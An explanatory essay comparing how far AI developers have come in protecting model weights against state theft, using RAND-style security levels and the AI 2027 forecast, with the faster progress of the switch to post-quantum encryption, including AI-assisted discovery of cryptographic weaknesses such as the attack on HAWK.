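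*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the methods that make AI systems better, which developers need to keep secret along with their weights. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect these methods, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. A developer could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose its lead to a rival that recruits the right employee. The paper lists 44 ways to steal such a method and recommends dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest of its five levels, developers might have to restrict travel and remote work, and some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

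### What AI 2027 predicted

Dean wrote *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It links security spending to how much a theft would harm the developer. In 2025, openly published models were close behind the leading ones, and developers gained more by giving about 1,000 employees broad access to the weights than by restricting it. Dean expected this to change in 2026, when models could noticeably speed up AI research. The company with the best model could then use it to build the next one sooner, so even a six-month lead would be worth protecting.

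In December 2024, Dean put the leading American startups at SL2 and expected them to reach SL3 during 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* summarizes a Financial Times report from December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If these sources are right, Dean's forecast was close and perhaps slightly early.

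The comparison is rough because Dean defines the levels more strictly than RAND does. A developer meets one of Dean's levels only if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of that class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Even at that standard, if a developer faces six independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

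It is harder to tell whether developers acted for the reason Dean gave. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development. This fits Dean's account, since a company whose models speed up its research has more to lose. But Anthropic's unreleased models had also found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, which could have prompted the same changes.

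Such a delay can cost far more than security equipment. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and its next model would raise that by 10 percent. A six-week delay would cost it about $580 million, none of which would appear in a security budget.

The rest of the forecast covers 2027. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model early that year. The developer responds by moving to SL4, the government steps in, and a top-priority effort gets from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. Dean thus expected developers to act much as Target did, speeding up only after a breach of their own. ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence of such a theft so far. The scenario reaches SL5 around the end of 2027, at least a few months before the Task Force's target, partly because it assumes heavy government support.

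Dean based some of these estimates on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Participants strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They also agreed that developers would probably need government help to reach SL5, and agreed less firmly that reaching it would take top-priority help and more than six months. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than other security professionals, so their agreement is only weak evidence about when a theft will happen. The polls also don't help decide between Dean's twelve months and the Task Force's three or four years, since both are longer than six months.

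### Thresholds that come too late

Developers' own safety frameworks also link security to capability, by setting the security standard that a model with a given dangerous capability must meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's standards, ASL-3, which is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, roughly the same range of attackers as SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states, especially if progress accelerated dramatically.

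The review scored Anthropic 10 percent on setting a measurable level of protection, because the framework had only a vague estimate of how much to devote to security. Without a number, outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has met its own standard.

A capability threshold can work as a trigger for SL3, which takes 6 to 12 months to reach. For SL5, that trigger comes years too late unless the developer has already built the parts that take longest. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes a similar point about the whole industry, that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build while AI models advance in months.

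Developers seem to have started late on both levels. RAND's priorities from May 2024 were feasible within a year. They don't cover all of SL3, but two well-funded companies were still at or just below that level two and a half years later. The Task Force started ten months after RAND's study and aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, OpenAI may have the models that most need SL5 before it can protect them, possibly a year or more before. Meeting the Task Force's date also depends on developers beginning the slow work now.

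### When quantum computers will arrive

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. Any computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, for example, but no ordinary computer can recover them from the result in a reasonable time, though a large quantum computer could. *Post-quantum* encryption runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematics that should resist attacks from both kinds of computer. NIST, the American standards agency, has published standards that include ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for the digital signatures that prove where a message or piece of software came from.

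In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely a quantum computer was to break this encryption by various dates. The experts' average estimate was 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen. A year earlier, the ten-year estimate was 14 to 34 percent.

The range of 28 to 49 percent hides how much the experts disagree. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives counts from which one can work out how the ten-year answers were spread:

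| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 7 |
| Between 5% and 30% | 6 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 7 |
| More than 70% | 6 |

The average is about 28 percent if every answer counts as the bottom of its band and about 49 percent if every answer counts as the top. The gap between these averages comes from the width of the bands. The experts' individual answers range from 5 percent or less to more than 99 percent.

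Because the answers are few and vary widely, a change in who replied could account for a good part of the rise since 2024. The number of experts has fallen from 37 in 2023 to 26, none of them based in China. Ivezic adds that several papers published just after the survey closed sharply cut the estimated size of the machine needed. Mosca, Piani and Ivezic all work for companies that advise on quantum threats, so they have some interest in an early date. Project Eleven (2026), a company that studies the threat to blockchains, puts the machine's arrival in 2033, with alternative scenarios of 2030 and 2042.

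### Deadlines, costs and progress

Before June 2026, American civilian agencies had until 2035 to replace their encryption. That month, the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* set an earlier deadline for their most important systems. Other governments have set their own deadlines.

| Who has to switch | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new American national security systems | January 1, 2027 |
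| American civilian agencies, most important systems | End of 2030 for secret keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| Operators of critical infrastructure in the European Union | End of 2030 |
| Canadian federal departments, high-priority systems | End of 2031 |
| Large British organizations | Plan by 2028, finish by 2035 |

The British dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and the Canadian and European dates come from Ivezic. Secret keys probably come first in the American order because an attacker can record messages now and read them later, which is the problem behind Mosca's inequality. Signatures are different because an attacker can't use a forged one until someone is able to make it.

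Even the earlier deadlines are late for long-lived secrets. If a government agency sends a file with the old encryption in December 2030 and a spy records it, the encryption has to hold until the end of 2040 to keep the file secret for ten years. Mosca and Piani's experts put the chance of a quantum computer able to break it by about then at 51 to 70 percent. A British company could send such a file in 2035 and need it kept secret until 2045. Of the 26 experts, 24 put the chance of such a computer by that date at about 50 percent or more.

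The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (July 2024) estimated that civilian agencies would need about $7.1 billion for the switch between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. Doing all of that work between June 2026 and the end of 2031 would cost about $1.3 billion a year. The actual cost could be lower, because the new deadlines cover only the most important systems, or higher, because rushed work tends to cost more. The estimate also leaves out national security systems and private companies. The 2026 order gives no cost estimate and depends on Congress for funding.

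Progress is uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum protection for secret keys. Browser makers and network companies added this protection through software updates, so most users didn't have to do anything.

Equipment is harder to change. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2, 2026, that operators may be unable to update signature checks built into a device after buying the device, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency also told operators of America's most sensitive systems to list where they use the old encryption. Making that list is an early step, so some of these systems probably still need years of work.

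### The attack on HAWK

The survey covers only quantum computers, but AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American post-quantum signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

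The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which makes an attacker's work far more than twice as easy. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the number of steps an attacker needs by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it yet, so the test cost much less than replacing HAWK in millions of devices would have.

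On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Experts told Fortune that it was very far from practical, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, said it did not improve on known attacks against the standards themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies.

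On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Anyone who plans around the date of a quantum computer now also has to allow for a mathematical break of the old encryption. If there is an independent 10 percent chance that someone finds a practical break within ten years, combining it with the survey's 28 to 49 percent gives a total of 35 to 54 percent. The total could be higher if AI also speeds up the design of quantum computers.

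The new encryption could fail too, as HAWK did. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends hybrid systems, in which an attacker must break several kinds of encryption to read the data. If the old kind has a 40 percent chance of failing and the new kind a 5 percent chance, a hybrid of the two has a 2 percent chance, assuming the failures are independent. Experts also advise *crypto-agility*, the ability to switch quickly from one form of encryption to another. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm. Crypto-agility protects against threats that no forecast has covered, but it costs extra because devices need spare memory and processing power for encryption that nobody has designed yet.

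### Why encryption is ahead

Developers don't publish what they spend on protecting weights, so it is easier to compare progress than budgets.

| | SL5 for model weights | Post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the date | Little | Little |
| Published standard | First draft, with major questions open | Finished standards from NIST |
| Legal deadline | Apparently none | 2030 and 2031 for important American systems |
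| Who pays | A few competing developers, partly through slower research | Many organizations, often through ordinary updates and purchases |

Agreement on the date is probably the weakest explanation, because quantum experts disagree roughly as much as AI forecasters do. Governments set deadlines anyway, and the United States moved its own forward by four to five years.

A finished standard seems to matter more. A buyer can write ML-KEM into a contract and test whether the product uses it. Nobody can do the same with SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether anyone can adequately vet staff, detect malicious training data or secure long-distance links. A government also can't sensibly set a 2030 deadline for something nobody has fully specified, which may partly explain why SL5 has no deadline.

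A legal deadline can prompt spending that no forecast would, though the American deadline may be weak. CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry* reports that it has no dedicated funding and that agencies that miss it must explain why to the White House budget office. The rule for national security purchases is probably more effective, because suppliers that don't comply risk losing sales.

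Commercial incentives also discourage AI developers from spending on SL5. A developer that isolates its network slows its own research while its rivals keep going, and much of the benefit goes to people whom a thief would otherwise have attacked. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wants government and industry to work together on protecting the most powerful models. It is still unclear how they would split the cost.

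SL5 is also harder, since it needs hardware that doesn't exist yet, and two cases are too few to separate all these explanations. But Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay for both defenses, so a difference in who pays can't fully explain why they are further ahead on replacing their encryption. They chose a date for that years before the American government's main deadlines. They already had finished standards to switch to, and they had learned of the danger through their own models. For protection against states, they have no finished standard, and no public theft has yet shown them how much harm going without that protection would do.
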